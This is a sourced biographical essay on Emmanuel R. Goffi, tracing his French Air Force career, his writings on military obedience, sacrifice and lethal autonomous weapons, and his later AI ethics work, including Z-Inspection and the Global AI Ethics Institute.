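# Emmanuel R. Goffi: from French Air Force officer to AI ethicist

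## Service in the French Air Force, 1992 to 2014

Emmanuel R. Goffi is an ethicist of artificial intelligence who works in Paris. He teaches ethics at ISEP, an engineering school, and is in charge of the subject there, according to *Emmanuel Goffi*, his contributor page on the French news site Atlantico. He also co-founded the Global AI Ethics Institute. He came to the field from the French Air Force, whereas most people in it came from philosophy, law or computer science. He joined the Air Force in 1992 as an electrical technician and later taught officer cadets there the rules of war.

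Few documents cover the first half of Goffi's service. Universities and conference hosts have published many short biographies of him, but nearly all start with his teaching. The dates and posts before 2007 come from an unsigned online biography that no service record or official notice supports, so they are probably right in outline but uncertain in detail. From 2009 onwards, there are documents written at the time, namely a thesis, a seminar programme and a conference programme.

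### From the ranks to a commission

Goffi entered the Air Force as a non-commissioned officer (NCO), one of the sergeants and senior specialists who do the skilled work of an air base under the command of officers. The Air Force still recruits electrical technicians at this level, and a recruitment sheet from the Armée de l'air (2020) outlines the entry process. Applicants first pass a selection on their written file, then go through aptitude tests, an English assessment, a fitness test, a medical, a security check and an interview about motivation. Those who succeed sign for five years, spend fifteen weeks at the NCO school in Rochefort, and go on to a military trade school. They can renew the contract and may later obtain permanent career status. The terms in 1992 may well have differed, but NCOs had to compete to become officers then, as they do now.

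Goffi did so in 2000, when he won a place at the École militaire de l'air, which trained serving NCOs for a commission after they had passed an internal competition. The similarly named École de l'air, the Air Force's main academy, takes most of its cadets young, from the preparatory classes that feed France's elite colleges. An official instruction from the Ministère des Armées lists the two schools separately.

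The route still exists under another name. The École de l'air et de l'espace (2025), as the academy is now called, publishes a leaflet for NCOs on the internal competitions that lead to a career commission. Successful candidates can join the mechanical branch, which includes aircraft engineering, cybersecurity and space, or the air-base branch, where jobs range from air traffic control and intelligence to human resources. Although Goffi had been an electrician, his first job as an officer, from 2001, was in personnel management, which now falls under the air-base branch.

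A later profile supports the account that he graduated from the École militaire de l'air, though only through its wording. *Emmanuel Goffi*, published by Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for technology start-ups, says he graduated from the "French Air Force Military Academy" and taught at the "École de l'air (French Air Force Academy)". "Military Academy" is more likely a literal translation of École militaire de l'air than a second name for the École de l'air. If so, he graduated from the NCOs' school and later returned to Salon-de-Provence, in the south of France, to teach at the other.

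### Staff work and the discovery of ethics

After working in personnel management, Goffi began drafting speeches in 2002 for the Air Force chief of staff, the general who heads the service. In 2003 he became an analyst in the defence ministry's communication office. The institutional notes about him do not mention these jobs, and no speech or analysis from those years carries his name, which is normal for that kind of work.

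Goffi then earned a master's degree in political science at Sciences Po, the Paris institute that trains much of France's political and administrative class, and spent time at the University of Queensland. His Creative Destruction Lab profile lists the degree, but the stay in Australia appears only in the unsigned biography.

In E-International Relations' *Interview* (2016), his longest first-person account of his education, Goffi recalled that he had once held a "very static perspective in which facts were given as truth", which he attributed to his military experience. That changed when he took a seminar on ethics in international relations at Sciences Po, taught by Ariel Colonomos, who later supervised his doctorate. Goffi described finding out that there was something outside his "small intellectual box" as both exciting and disturbing.

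He named constructivism as the other big influence. This approach to international relations explains conduct by the shared ideas and identities that people have built. A constructivist would explain why a soldier stands his ground by looking at what he, his unit and his country believe a soldier to be, and how they came to believe it. Goffi reached the approach first through the philosophy of Kant, Hannah Arendt, Emmanuel Levinas and Axel Honneth, and only later through social science, where he singled out two works. In *The Social Construction of Reality*, Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann argued that institutions that seem natural are habits people have made and then forgotten making. James March and Johan Olsen's "logic of appropriateness" is the idea that people often decide by asking what someone in their position is supposed to do, without weighing the consequences. That idea probably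 struck Goffi because he had spent his working life in uniform.

Goffi gave this account in 2016, after his doctorate, and it calls for some caution because people tend to make the story of their own conversions neater than it was. But the order of events is consistent with it. No publications of his from before Sciences Po have surfaced, and everything he published afterwards deals with military morality or something close to it.

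Goffi then took a research master's at the Institut d'études politiques in Aix-en-Provence while already teaching at the academy. His Creative Destruction Lab profile lists the degree as political science, and the defence ministry's library catalogue describes the programme more specifically as comparative military history, geostrategy, defence and security. He wrote his 158-page thesis, *La morale dans les armées françaises au XXIème siècle* (2009), under the historian André-Paul Comor. In it, Goffi examines whether morality is an acceptable constraint on the armed forces, the question in his subtitle, and discusses the legality and legitimacy of wars, the use of force, military hierarchy and the individual soldier's responsibility. He entered the thesis for a prize at the Institut des hautes études de défense nationale, the state's institute for defence studies. He signed it "Capitaine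 (Air)", so he had reached captain by 2009, and he was still a captain when E-International Relations interviewed him in 2016.

### Teaching the law of armed conflict

Goffi taught international relations, ethics and the law of armed conflict at the academy in Salon from 2007 to 2012. The law of armed conflict is the set of international rules on how war may be fought, and it applies regardless of who started the war or why. It governs whom and what a force may attack, how it must treat prisoners and the wounded, and which weapons are banned. Its main texts are the Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocols. The rules matter to cadets because cadets may be giving orders under fire within a few years, and officers can be tried for crimes their subordinates commit.

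The best evidence for this period is the programme of an international seminar that the Écoles d'officiers de l'armée de l'air (2010), the group of officer schools at Salon, planned for 20 to 22 April 2010. Captain Goffi was one of four organisers and one of two contacts for participants. Patrick Robinson, then president of the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, was to give the opening lecture. The other speakers included a former president of the same tribunal, a delegate from the International Committee of the Red Cross and the head of the French defence staff's operational law section.

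The seminar's theme was human security, the idea that security policy should protect people as well as borders. The United Nations had promoted it in a 1994 report as a way to free individuals from want and fear. Ten years later, a group of experts proposed a version for the European Union, with seven principles for operations and a dedicated force of 15,000. Participants were to discuss what the idea meant for officers who plan and run missions under the law of armed conflict. The scheduled speakers included Mary Kaldor of the London School of Economics, one of the best-known advocates of human security, and officers with first-hand accounts of Ivory Coast in 2004 and of Afghanistan.

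The academy's work that spring led to *Les Conflits et le droit* (2011), which Goffi edited with Grégory Boutherin, a fellow captain on the organising team. According to its catalogue entry, the book came from a seminar on 7 and 8 April 2010, about two weeks before the dates in the programme. The catalogue may be wrong, the seminar may have been moved, or the academy may have held two events that month. The programme is more direct evidence of what the organisers planned, but it can't confirm what happened.

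In June 2011 Goffi spoke in Paris at *Éthique et alliances* (2011), a conference held by Euro-ISME, the European branch of the International Society for Military Ethics. The programme lists him as a captain and a lecturer in international relations and the law of armed conflict at the academy. His talk was called "Explaining Ethics to Airmen: Food for Thought", and he shared the panel with speakers from the US National Defense University and King's College London. By then he had also turned his thesis subject into a book, *Les armées françaises face à la morale* (2011). General Denis Mercier, who had commanded the Salon schools at the time of the seminar, wrote the preface.

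Goffi's answers about law and ethics in the 2016 interview are in tension. He argued that new kinds of war and new technology had slowly made international law obsolete, and that people turn to moral rules when formal ones fail. Yet when the interviewer asked whether the American drone programme was ethical, he replied that ethics could not settle the question objectively and that international law could. The two views are compatible if, for instance, law is the better standard wherever it still works, but he didn't say this explicitly.

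### The course that became a European module

The academy's teaching on the law of armed conflict also reached other countries through a scheme known in the field as "Military Erasmus", after the EU's student exchange programme. EU defence ministers launched it in November 2008. Paile (2014), in *European Education and Training for Young Officers*, described the problem it was meant to solve: European officers increasingly served together but still trained separately. Most exchanges between academies amounted to courtesy visits, and countries had little confidence in one another's courses, so time abroad usually added to a cadet's national training rather than replacing any of it.

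The European Security and Defence College, a network of national institutes with a secretariat in Brussels, took charge of the scheme. A working party of academy representatives, the Implementation Group, first met in February 2009 and pursued what it called "quick wins". One of these was a set of common modules, courses of at least a week that cadets from any member state could attend. Either the group wrote a module or an academy opened one of its existing courses to foreigners. By March 2014, when Paile's booklet appeared, the modules included the law of armed conflict, maritime leadership and peace-support operations.

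The module came from France. Every page of its 2016 description, *Law of Armed Conflict*, published by Austria's officer school, the Theresan Military Academy, is headed "Original: French AFA" (Air Force Academy). The current version, *Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), on the EMILYO scheme's website, has the same label.

The course is worth two European study credits, or fifty hours of work. Students spend ten hours studying basic principles, definitions and international criminal justice online. They spend sixteen on group work and case studies, in which they answer questions about a written description of a situation. Four hours cover the legal setting of operations, including United Nations mandates and rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. An introduction and two tests take another four, and private study takes the remaining sixteen.

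In 2016 the module aimed to introduce cadets to the basic legal texts and their own responsibilities, including the duty to report breaches. The 2024 revision has a more managerial aim, which is to analyse how the legal framework affects operational effectiveness. Other countries have also taken up the course. Difesa Online, an Italian defence news site, reported on a session for 42 students in Turin in spring 2022.

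Goffi's own part in the course is unproven. The module descriptions name four people who revised the text, none of them French Air Force staff, and credit the original only to the academy. Goffi was teaching the subject at Salon when the Implementation Group began collecting modules in 2009, stayed until 2012, and helped run the academy's international seminar on the same body of law. It would be surprising if he had no part in the course, but colleagues taught and organised alongside him, and no EU or academy document names him as its author.

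### Paris, and the count of years

In 2012 Goffi left Salon for the Centre d'études stratégiques aérospatiales (CESA), the Air Force's strategic studies centre in Paris. He spent two years there as an analyst and research associate and co-edited a large volume on drones. He also taught international relations at a diplomatic studies institute in Marseille and at two business schools in Paris, but his profiles don't give dates for this teaching. In 2014 he took leave from the Air Force and moved to Canada.

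Biographies of Goffi give different lengths for his service. E-International Relations introduced him in 2016 as an officer with 22 years of service, while a University of Manitoba staff note gives 25 years in the Air Force and Creative Destruction Lab gives 27. The 25-year figure is unexplained, but 22 years fits the period from 1992 to the start of his leave in 2014, and 27 fits if the five years on leave before his formal retirement in 2019 are counted.

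The figure of 25 years is hard to explain. Counting from 1992, it leads to 2017, when nothing in his known service changed. The Manitoba note lists publications up to October 2020, so its present version must be later than 2017. Someone may have written the sentence in 2017 and nobody updated it, or 25 may just be a round number.

Goffi was an NCO for his first eight years, until he entered the École militaire de l'air in 2000, and then an officer for at most fourteen years before he went on leave. The description of him as an officer for 22 years is therefore wrong, whichever end date is used. Whoever wrote the introduction probably made the error. In the interview itself, Goffi spoke only of his "twenty-two years in the French forces", which is accurate.

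None of the three biographical notes mentions an operational deployment or any work on weapons systems, although Goffi later wrote about drones and armed robots. In the interview he said of the search for old solutions to new wars that "we used it in Afghanistan and we failed", but "we" there means France and its allies, and he did not claim to have been there. His first trade was technical, though nothing connects it with weapons. Every post on record after 2000 was in an office or a classroom. When he wrote about what soldiers believe about courage and death, he drew on two decades among them, first as a colleague of sergeants and then as a teacher of future officers, and apparently not on combat.

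## Writings on obedience, sacrifice and armed robots, 2009 to 2016

In these years Goffi wrote about whether soldiers must obey orders, whether the state can require them to die, and who is responsible when a machine kills. Much of this work draws on Immanuel Kant's idea that a person who follows a rule only because someone else set it is not yet acting morally.

Goffi's 2009 master's thesis looked at wars that terrorists, mercenaries, the media and new technology had changed. In the book based on it, *Les armées françaises face à la morale* (2011), he wrote that governments decide on military action and regularly defend it on moral grounds when they can't defend it on legal ones. He saw a paradox in requiring soldiers to behave beyond reproach in the field while carrying out missions that may be morally doubtful. He asked whether it was acceptable to make them carry the moral weight of the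 nation's decisions.

In 2011 Goffi saw moral responsibility as a burden that others had put on soldiers, but in 2013 he wanted soldiers to take on more of it.

### Obedience and low-cost deontology

In 2013, Goffi published the essay "Expression libre" in an issue of the French army journal *Inflexions* devoted to courage. He started from an old barracks saying that to think is to begin to disobey. French officers often cited ethics, he wrote, but mostly as rhetoric and public relations. He argued that they practised a "low cost" ethics based on a shallow reading of Kant's deontology, which judges acts by duties rather than results. In this version, which he later called low-cost deontology, a soldier behaves ethically if he applies the Code du soldat, the army's code of conduct. Goffi thought this suited some commanders because philosophy gives subordinates tools for questioning them.

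Kant, however, distinguished acting in conformity with duty from acting from duty. In his example, a shopkeeper charges everyone a fair price because cheating is bad for business. He does what duty requires, but for profit, so the act has no moral worth. The same is true of a soldier who spares a prisoner only because the code requires it and he fears the penalty. To act from duty, the soldier would have to see for himself that he could want everyone to follow the principle he is acting on, a test Kant called the categorical imperative. Kant called giving laws to oneself in this way autonomy, and made it the supreme principle of morality. Goffi concluded that applying the code does not guarantee morality and that soldiers need freedom of mind to do their duty in Kant's sense.

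The distinction proves less than Goffi later needed, because it is about motives. The shopkeeper earns no moral credit for his honesty, but he still owes his customers a fair price. Similarly, a soldier may be obliged to follow an order even if he gets no credit for following it out of habit. Kant wrote in his 1784 essay on enlightenment that an officer on duty must obey but should be free to criticise the service publicly as a scholar.

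"Expression libre" mostly argues for that second freedom. Goffi pointed out that French military law limits what soldiers may say but doesn't forbid them to hold or express opinions. He thought the real obstacles were superiors who used vague wording to impose their own views, and soldiers too timid to risk displeasing them.

To explain the timidity, he turned to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale, published in 1963. An experimenter told volunteers to give increasingly strong electric shocks to another person, an accomplice who received none. In Goffi's figures, 65% obeyed, but only 20.5% when the experimenter was physically absent. In 2010 a French television programme repeated part of the procedure, and 81% continued to the last shock, of 460 volts. Goffi wondered what the result would be in an army, where obedience is a legal duty. He had no data on this, and he could have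 discussed the 20.5% figure further. If obedience falls by two-thirds when the person in charge is absent, an army that relies on passive obedience has a practical problem, because soldiers often work out of their commander's sight.

French law also forbids soldiers to carry out a manifestly illegal order. Goffi replied that he was asking about morality, and that it would be hypocritical to pretend that every soldier knew enough law to recognise such an order or would refuse one he recognised. He had taught that law to future officers for five years, so he had some basis for the remark.

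His remedy was the courage to practise *parrhesia*, a Greek idea that Michel Foucault had revived in his last lectures. It means telling the whole truth as one sees it, whatever the risk, and it also takes courage from the listener, who has to accept something unwelcome. Goffi's model officer was Charles de Gaulle, who in 1932 had praised the "man of character" able to say no. De Gaulle left for England in 1940, a court sentenced him to death in his absence, and the French forces now commemorate his appeal every 18 June. Goffi insisted that de Gaulle had wanted officers to obey intelligently, not to disobey, but 1940 is an awkward example of this because de Gaulle disobeyed.

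Goffi made a stronger claim in "There is No Real Moral Obligation to Obey Orders", his chapter in *When Soldiers Say No*, a collection Ashgate published in January 2014. The book is about selective conscientious objection, in which a soldier refuses a particular war rather than all wars. Goffi argued that low-cost deontology deprives soldiers of their moral autonomy and leads to irresponsibility, because they passively obey rules and orders that are themselves subjective and partial. He distinguished the legal obligation to obey from a moral one. He also wanted the French forces to add utilitarianism, which judges acts by their results, to their moral reasoning. In a review of the collection, Yiannaros (2014) took him to mean that soldiers should be free to refuse conflicts they morally disagree with.

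The traditional reply is that an army only works if people do what they are told. Field Marshal Montgomery, whom *Unjust War and a Soldier's Moral Dilemma* quotes, held that a soldier must "obey all commands without question". According to an article on War on the Rocks, a defence website, it is critical to any military that orders are carried out reliably, but nearly everyone accepts some exceptions. Goffi accepted much of this in "Expression libre", writing that discipline has to be the rule where any decision can have serious consequences, and that training in obedience is indisputably necessary.

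Goffi's call for utilitarianism makes the reply stronger. If the army has misread Kant, the obvious solution is to read him properly. A soldier who weighs results instead has to consider what happens to a unit whose members can't rely on one another to follow orders, and he will usually conclude that he should obey.

Two other contributors to the book took the opposite side. According to Yiannaros, David Fisher preferred to train people to fight justly, without letting them judge the operation itself. Melissa Bergeron argued that volunteers make a binding agreement when they join, and that the government is responsible for keeping them out of unjust wars. Both she and Goffi appealed to the social contract. In "Expression libre" he had quoted Rousseau's claim that to give up one's freedom is to give up being human, so in his view enlistment could not include a promise to stop thinking. That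 supports a soldier's right to form his own judgement, but it doesn't show that he may act on it whenever he likes.

The disagreement is partly factual, about what happens to an army that lets its members choose their wars. Wilson, in a review for the London School of Economics, complained that the chapters for and against were almost entirely philosophical and gave little attention to discipline or to how a right of refusal would work. The book's country studies suggest that armies can cope with occasional refusals. Jürgen Rose, a German staff officer, refused to provide logistic support for a Tornado aircraft mission in Afghanistan, and his superiors moved him to another division of his department. Britain has had very few cases and has treated them leniently. These cases provide little evidence of what would happen if hundreds of soldiers refused at once.

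Goffi argued well against unthinking obedience, but his case for the claim in his chapter's title is weak. A soldier has moral reasons to obey most orders, because he promised to and because other people's lives depend on it. A bad enough order or war outweighs those reasons, but the army's poor teaching of Kant does not remove them.

### The duty to die

In his doctorate, Goffi questioned the duty of French soldiers to give their lives. The 1972 general statute for military personnel, which set out soldiers' duties, already demanded a "spirit of sacrifice". Parliament's 2005 revision added that this could extend to the supreme sacrifice, meaning the soldier's own death. In *Supreme sacrifice, a critical approach of the construction of a myth*, Goffi (2015) asked why anyone had thought the addition necessary if readiness to die for the nation is already the essence of being a soldier.

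Goffi took a constructivist approach to sacrifice. He argued, roughly, that a society admires warriors who face death without trembling, and that people who join the forces take on this identity and the role that comes with it, which is to risk their lives for the community. Over generations, institutions turn that expectation into tradition and then into law, until people see it as a plain fact about soldiering. In his interview with E-International Relations, Goffi traced the ideal back to the Greek hoplites, infantrymen who fought at close quarters, and said he had seen that the French forces still prized it.

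According to the thesis, sacrifice is fundamentally a religious and economic practice. It is religious because the soldier gives his life to something he places above himself, such as God, a king or the nation, and economic because he gives it in exchange for gratitude. Without these, Goffi argued, nobody can demand the sacrifice, and a law should not impose it. Under the same article of the statute, soldiers' duties deserve the respect of citizens and the consideration of the nation, which is a trace of this exchange.

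His case study was Afghanistan, where French officers fought an enemy who was not invading France, so the old justification for dying, defence of the homeland, didn't apply. Goffi argued that political leaders supplied a new one through what international relations scholars call securitisation. They presented a problem as a threat to survival, which made exceptional measures seem acceptable. In his view, they misleadingly described the intervention as a war to protect liberal democracies from terrorism, and this preserved the ideal of supreme sacrifice.

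A duty can bind people even if they constructed it, just as people still owe debts although money is a construct. Goffi's conclusion therefore depends on his claim that France no longer has the beliefs that made the demand for sacrifice reasonable. He told E-International Relations that the French nation-state was no longer a "deity entitled to request sacrifice", but he offered no evidence there of what French citizens or soldiers thought. The 2005 amendment fits his account, because legislators seldom write down what everyone takes for granted. It also fits a more ordinary explanation. France had recently ended conscription, and lawyers updating a statute more than thirty years old may have wanted to spell out what volunteers were agreeing to.

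The point about Afghanistan covers only distant operations. But if the nation really has lost its authority over people's lives, France could not demand the sacrifice even against an invader, which is a much harder position to defend.

### Drones, robots and responsibility

Drones threatened the same ideal in another way. In the interview, Goffi described courage as mastering the fear of death, which someone who kills from a safe distance has little need to do. Without the need for courage, soldiers lose part of their identity. Goffi had worked on drones since his time at the Air Force's strategic studies centre, where he co-edited *Les drones aériens : passé, présent et avenir* (2013), a volume of more than forty contributions.

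A remotely piloted drone still has a human pilot, whereas a lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. Goffi wrote about such weapons in "The morality of lethal autonomous machines", in CRUSER (2012), the newsletter of a robotics consortium at the US Naval Postgraduate School. He was answering Ronald Arkin, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech who argued that robots could behave more ethically than soldiers because they have no feelings and would act only on the rules in their software.

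Goffi replied that the debate had confused two meanings of autonomy. Technical autonomy is the ability to act without immediate or continuous human control, and he expected machines to gain more of it. Moral autonomy is Kant's notion of a will that makes its own law. It requires intentions, self-awareness and a learned understanding of good and bad. A machine that runs on software remains to some degree under outside control, so Goffi called it a "conceptual misnomer" to speak of its moral autonomy. He would soon say something similar about soldiers. Arkin's robot would be a perfect deontologist of a shallow kind, since it would apply a code that others had written and never ask whether the code was right.

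None of this refutes Arkin's practical claim. If a machine without morals shot fewer civilians than frightened nineteen-year-old soldiers do, that would be a reason to use it, whatever philosophers called its behaviour. George Lucas, an ethics professor at the school, made this argument in a reply in the same issue. He agreed with Goffi's distinction and pointed out that a cruise missile and his robot vacuum cleaner were both autonomous in the technical sense. He wrote that armed forces needed reliable machines that kept to the law of armed conflict, not machines with a conscience, which would be much harder to engineer.

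Lucas also thought that critics worried needlessly about who would answer for a robot's war crimes, but Goffi shared their concern. That June he told *The Economist*, in a passage quoted in Carnegie Council's *The New Assassination Bureau* (2012), that more autonomous robots would make it very difficult to find a human to hold accountable for a "bloody blunder". It could be the programmer, the designer, the manufacturer, the person overseeing the machine or that person's superiors. In 2012, then, he held that the machine can't be responsible and that some human presumably is, but that it would be hard to say which one.

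The philosopher Robert Sparrow had reached a bleaker conclusion in his 2007 paper "Killer Robots", arguing that nobody would be morally responsible for the harm an autonomous weapon did. He reasoned that programmers can't foresee everything a truly autonomous system will do, commanders can't control it once they have sent it out, and punishing a machine makes no sense. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes Sparrow's paper as the fullest version of this objection. Goffi saw the difficulty as too many parties who might be responsible, which courts and legislators could in principle settle by assigning liability in advance. On Sparrow's view, such a law would only make a scapegoat of someone who didn't deserve the blame.

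Goffi's premise that a robot always depends on rules that people wrote gives him a partial answer to Sparrow, since it means there is always a person behind what the robot does. But the premise suits the rule-based machines he had in mind in 2012 better than systems that learn from data, whose makers don't write each rule and often can't explain a particular decision.

In February 2013 Goffi took part in an expert consultation held by Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. In his report that April (United Nations, 2013), Heyns recommended that states suspend certain activities connected with lethal autonomous robots and called for a high-level panel to work out a policy. He warned that there might be no adequate way to assign legal responsibility for what the robots did. Goffi had raised a similar problem the year before, but so had others, and his attendance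 doesn't show that he influenced the report.

Later writers have mostly tried to avoid Sparrow's conclusion. Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018), in *Lethal Military Robots*, argued that commanders typically remain responsible even when a robot acts autonomously. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defended the use of such weapons in principle and denied that responsibility was the crucial moral question. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) treats AI as the latest step, after artillery and strategic bombing, in a long effort to strike from further away, and holds that the moral structure of war stays the same. France has tried to stop the problem from arising. The defence ministry's ethics committee, in its *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems*, rejected fully autonomous weapons but accepted partly autonomous ones as long as humans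 stay in command and the chain of command is unbroken, which in effect assigns responsibility to the superiors, the last of Goffi's candidates.

By the 2016 interview, Goffi was less worried about drones than many critics. He doubted that they would draw the United States into wars it could avoid without them. He said that states that want a war will wage one with whatever they have, and that crossbows, muskets and tanks had made fighting easier too. But he also described war as a matter of costs and benefits. If that is right, a weapon that lowers the costs should make some wars more likely. He gave a reason to expect this himself when he said that drones are less visible than troops, sideline the public and make governments feel less accountable.

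In the same interview, Goffi explained why he preferred to judge the American drone programme by law rather than ethics. He said people under attack can fairly call drones unethical because they get no chance to prepare for combat, while the country using them can call them ethical because they protect it. He thought drones no less ethical than roadside bombs or suicide attacks, and said every means of killing leads to the same dispute. International law at least offers a standard independent of both sides, and he accused the United States of bypassing it, for example by violating other states' sovereignty.

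This is hard to reconcile with "Expression libre", where he had dismissed the legality of an order as irrelevant. If ethics is too subjective to judge a drone programme, it is not clear why a soldier should trust his own ethical judgement enough to refuse a war. If law is the right test, the soldier must again apply rules that someone else wrote. Goffi said in the interview that people turn to moral norms when they can't rely on legal ones, but this doesn't resolve the problem, because by his own account each side would reach a different answer by applying those norms. One could resolve it by distinguishing outsiders from soldiers. Outsiders comparing the conduct of states need a common standard, and law comes closest to one, while a soldier deciding what he can take part in must also answer to his own conscience. Goffi did not make that distinction in the interview, so his advice to soldiers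 conflicts with his advice to observers.

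## Canada, the return to Paris and the Global AI Ethics Institute, 2014 to 2026

Goffi took leave from the Air Force in 2014 and moved to Winnipeg, where he became a research fellow at the University of Manitoba's Centre for Defence and Security Studies. He retired from the Air Force in 2019, and by mid-2020 he was writing for a Paris observatory on ethics and AI. No official notice of the leave or the retirement has been found, but both dates fit the lengths of service that Goffi and his hosts have given.

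### Five years in Canada

After the move, Goffi had a new employer but at first kept working on the same subject. He finished his doctorate on the supreme sacrifice in 2015, and the interview he gave the following year was still largely about drones and military courage. Speakers Academy, a speakers' agency, says he taught at Brandon University, the University of Manitoba and the International College of Manitoba, which prepares students from abroad for the University of Manitoba. It gives no course titles or dates. He had been teaching international relations and military ethics since 2007, so he probably continued to teach them in Canada, but this is a guess.

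The fellowship has no published dates either. Profiles written after his return to Paris still list it, so by then it was probably a loose association rather than a job.

His main publication from the second half of this period is a research report of June 2017 for the Centre FrancoPaix, a peace-studies centre at the Université du Québec à Montréal. It examined Operation Barkhane, the French campaign against jihadist groups in the Sahel, and its title placed the operation between "tactical victories" and "strategic failure". French troops were still fighting there, and Goffi was formally still an officer. Four years earlier he had complained that French soldiers were too timid to use the freedom of expression the law allowed them. He used that freedom in this report, although an officer on leave in Canada had less to fear from his superiors than one at Salon.

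### The turn to AI

The University of Manitoba's list of his selected publications includes nothing between that report and the summer of 2020, and then eight items dated 2020, all on AI, data or robots. Because the list is only a selection, the gap may be smaller than it looks, but his subject clearly changed.

Goffi's profiles don't explain why his focus turned to AI. His Creative Destruction Lab profile and the Podbean notes for *Creating Ethical & Diverse AI*, an undated podcast interview, both say in nearly the same words that he worked on lethal autonomous weapons before his focus turned to AI. The shared wording suggests that both copied a text he supplied.

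In his own remarks, Goffi came closest to explaining the move in a November 2024 talk, which SoDigital's *Éthique et Gouvernance de l'IA* (2024) summarises. The host was Global AI, a Swiss association separate from his own similarly named institute. Goffi told the audience that the military remains largely exempt from ethical norms on AI, and that technology developed for defence can influence civilian life. If he is right, it makes sense to work on both military and civilian AI, because some of the technology starts in defence and much of its effect will be felt elsewhere. But he gave the talk about five years after the move, and the summary doesn't present his remarks as an account of his own career.

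His publications from 2020 suggest a less philosophical route to AI, through the questions a lecturer in international relations would ask. In *Diplomatie*, a French magazine on world affairs, he wrote about AI as a source of international power and, with Louis Colin, about the American and Chinese technology giants. In October he published pieces on data as a strategic resource and on the geopolitics of AI ethics. Only one title from that year, on how robots affect human behaviour, is close to his 2012 argument with Ronald Arkin about whether a machine could be moral.

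The prospect of work probably also drew Goffi to AI ethics, though he hasn't said so. An expert group set up by the European Commission published its ethics guidelines for AI in April 2019, the year he retired. Companies and engineering schools soon needed people who could explain such documents, and he had spent years explaining rules to officer cadets.

### Posts in Paris

Goffi's first known post after his return was at the Institut libre d'étude des relations internationales (ILERI), a private school of international relations. He was professor of ethics there and directed Creéia, a centre for research and expertise on ethics and AI. Speakers Academy, which lists these posts, also describes him as an expert with the Institut Sapiens, a Paris think tank, and as a teacher at Eurosaé in Paris and La Cité collégiale, a college in Ottawa.

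By the time of the University of Manitoba's note, which dates from October 2020 or later, he was director of the Institut Sapiens observatory on ethics and AI and an associate professor at aivancity, a school in Cachan, just south of Paris, that teaches AI, its social effects and business. The note omits ILERI and Creéia, which he most likely left during 2020, since the observatory was publishing his work by 24 July of that year.

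Goffi is recorded at Sciences Po as a student and doctoral researcher, and none of his profiles lists a teaching post there.

### Frankfurt and Z-Inspection

Goffi was also an instructor and research associate at the Frankfurt Big Data Lab, part of Goethe University. Through the lab he joined the work on Z-Inspection, a method that teams of outside experts use to judge whether an AI system is trustworthy. Its developers began work in late 2018 and first tried it on a device that predicts heart disease.

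The method builds on the Commission's 2019 guidelines, which require AI to be lawful, robust and ethical. The guidelines set out four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They add seven more concrete requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability. In *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2021), Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues objected that the guidelines are mainly a static checklist. The checklist doesn't explain, for example, what fairness means in a hospital, and it doesn't account for systems that change over time.

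Z-Inspection tries to fix this in three phases. In the first, the organisers check that the experts have no conflict of interest with the system's owners, assemble a team from several disciplines and agree on what the assessment will cover. In the second, the team writes scenarios of the system in use and describes the ethical, technical and legal problems in its own words before matching them to the EU's principles and requirements. It also checks the system developers' claims, and may repeat these steps several times. The last phase produces recommendations and, where necessary, a plan for monitoring the system after launch, which the method's developers call "ethical maintenance".

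The 2021 paper applied the method to emergency calls in Copenhagen. Dispatchers there had been missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital, so they couldn't tell those callers how to start resuscitation. A machine-learning system, trained on recordings of calls from 2014, now analysed calls as they happened and alerted dispatchers to likely cases. It had been in use since autumn 2020, so the team was assessing a system already being used in real emergencies. The paper reports a first stage of the assessment and leaves the final results to a later paper.

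Goffi was one of the paper's forty authors, alongside doctors, lawyers, engineers and other philosophers. Global CIO Forum's *Emmanuel R. Goffi* lists him as a research member of the initiative. His share of the work is unclear, so this evidence doesn't justify crediting him with the method.

He had accused the French forces of low-cost deontology, in which a soldier's only ethical duty is to apply the code. A developer who thinks ticking seven boxes is enough makes the same mistake. Z-Inspection would probably appeal to him because it makes people argue about a real case before they reach the boxes. It is only a partial remedy, though, because the team still measures the system against principles that the EU's experts chose. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a recent assessment in South Korea of a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes from patients' genes. The assessors added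 a human rights review, using a Council of Europe method and the standards that apply in Korea, but they still judged the tool mainly against the European principles.

### The Global AI Ethics Institute

Goffi is co-founder and co-director of the Global AI Ethics Institute. According to Mirovinsko's *Aco Momčilović*, a speaker profile for a 2024 event in Zagreb, the institute began in Paris in 2021, and Momčilović holds the same two titles. Momčilović also runs a human resources consultancy called FutureHR, lectures at business schools and researches what he calls "national AI capital". No third founder appears in either man's profiles.

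Goffi's papers support the date. The Copenhagen study, received by the journal in February 2021, lists his affiliation as the Institut Sapiens observatory. *Escaping the Western Cosm-Ethical Hegemony* (2021), submitted at the end of March, lists the Global AI Ethics Institute. Both were published in July, eight days apart. He may have updated the second affiliation before publication, so the institute existed by July at the latest and possibly by March.

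The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Global AI Ethics Institute* describes the institute as a not-for-profit organisation that wants to prevent a "cultural hegemony" in AI ethics, on the grounds that this could threaten human dignity and international stability. The concern with stability reflects Goffi's training in international relations and is unusual in a field that mostly discusses bias and privacy. It is unknown who funds the institute.

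The institute states its aims most fully in a press release reproduced in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Global AI Ethics Institute Launches New Competition Calling for AI Research Submissions* (2024). It calls itself the only global think tank to look at AI ethics "through cultural lenses" and promises to explore a new multilateral framework for governing AI. VatorNews' *The Global AI Ethics Institute launches white paper contest* (2024) repeats much of this language but omits the word "only".

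The release announced a more modest project. In October 2024 the institute offered a $1,000 prize for a paper on AI ethics, with "AI, ethics and the future of work" as the first topic. Entries had to have appeared in a journal, newspaper, magazine or book during 2024, so the prize rewarded existing research rather than funding new work. VatorNews gave the deadline as 20 December, but the press release gave it as the end of the year. The institute, whose research director was Kevin LaGrandeur, was to announce a winner in January 2025, and VatorNews reported that the winning paper would form part of the institute's first white paper.

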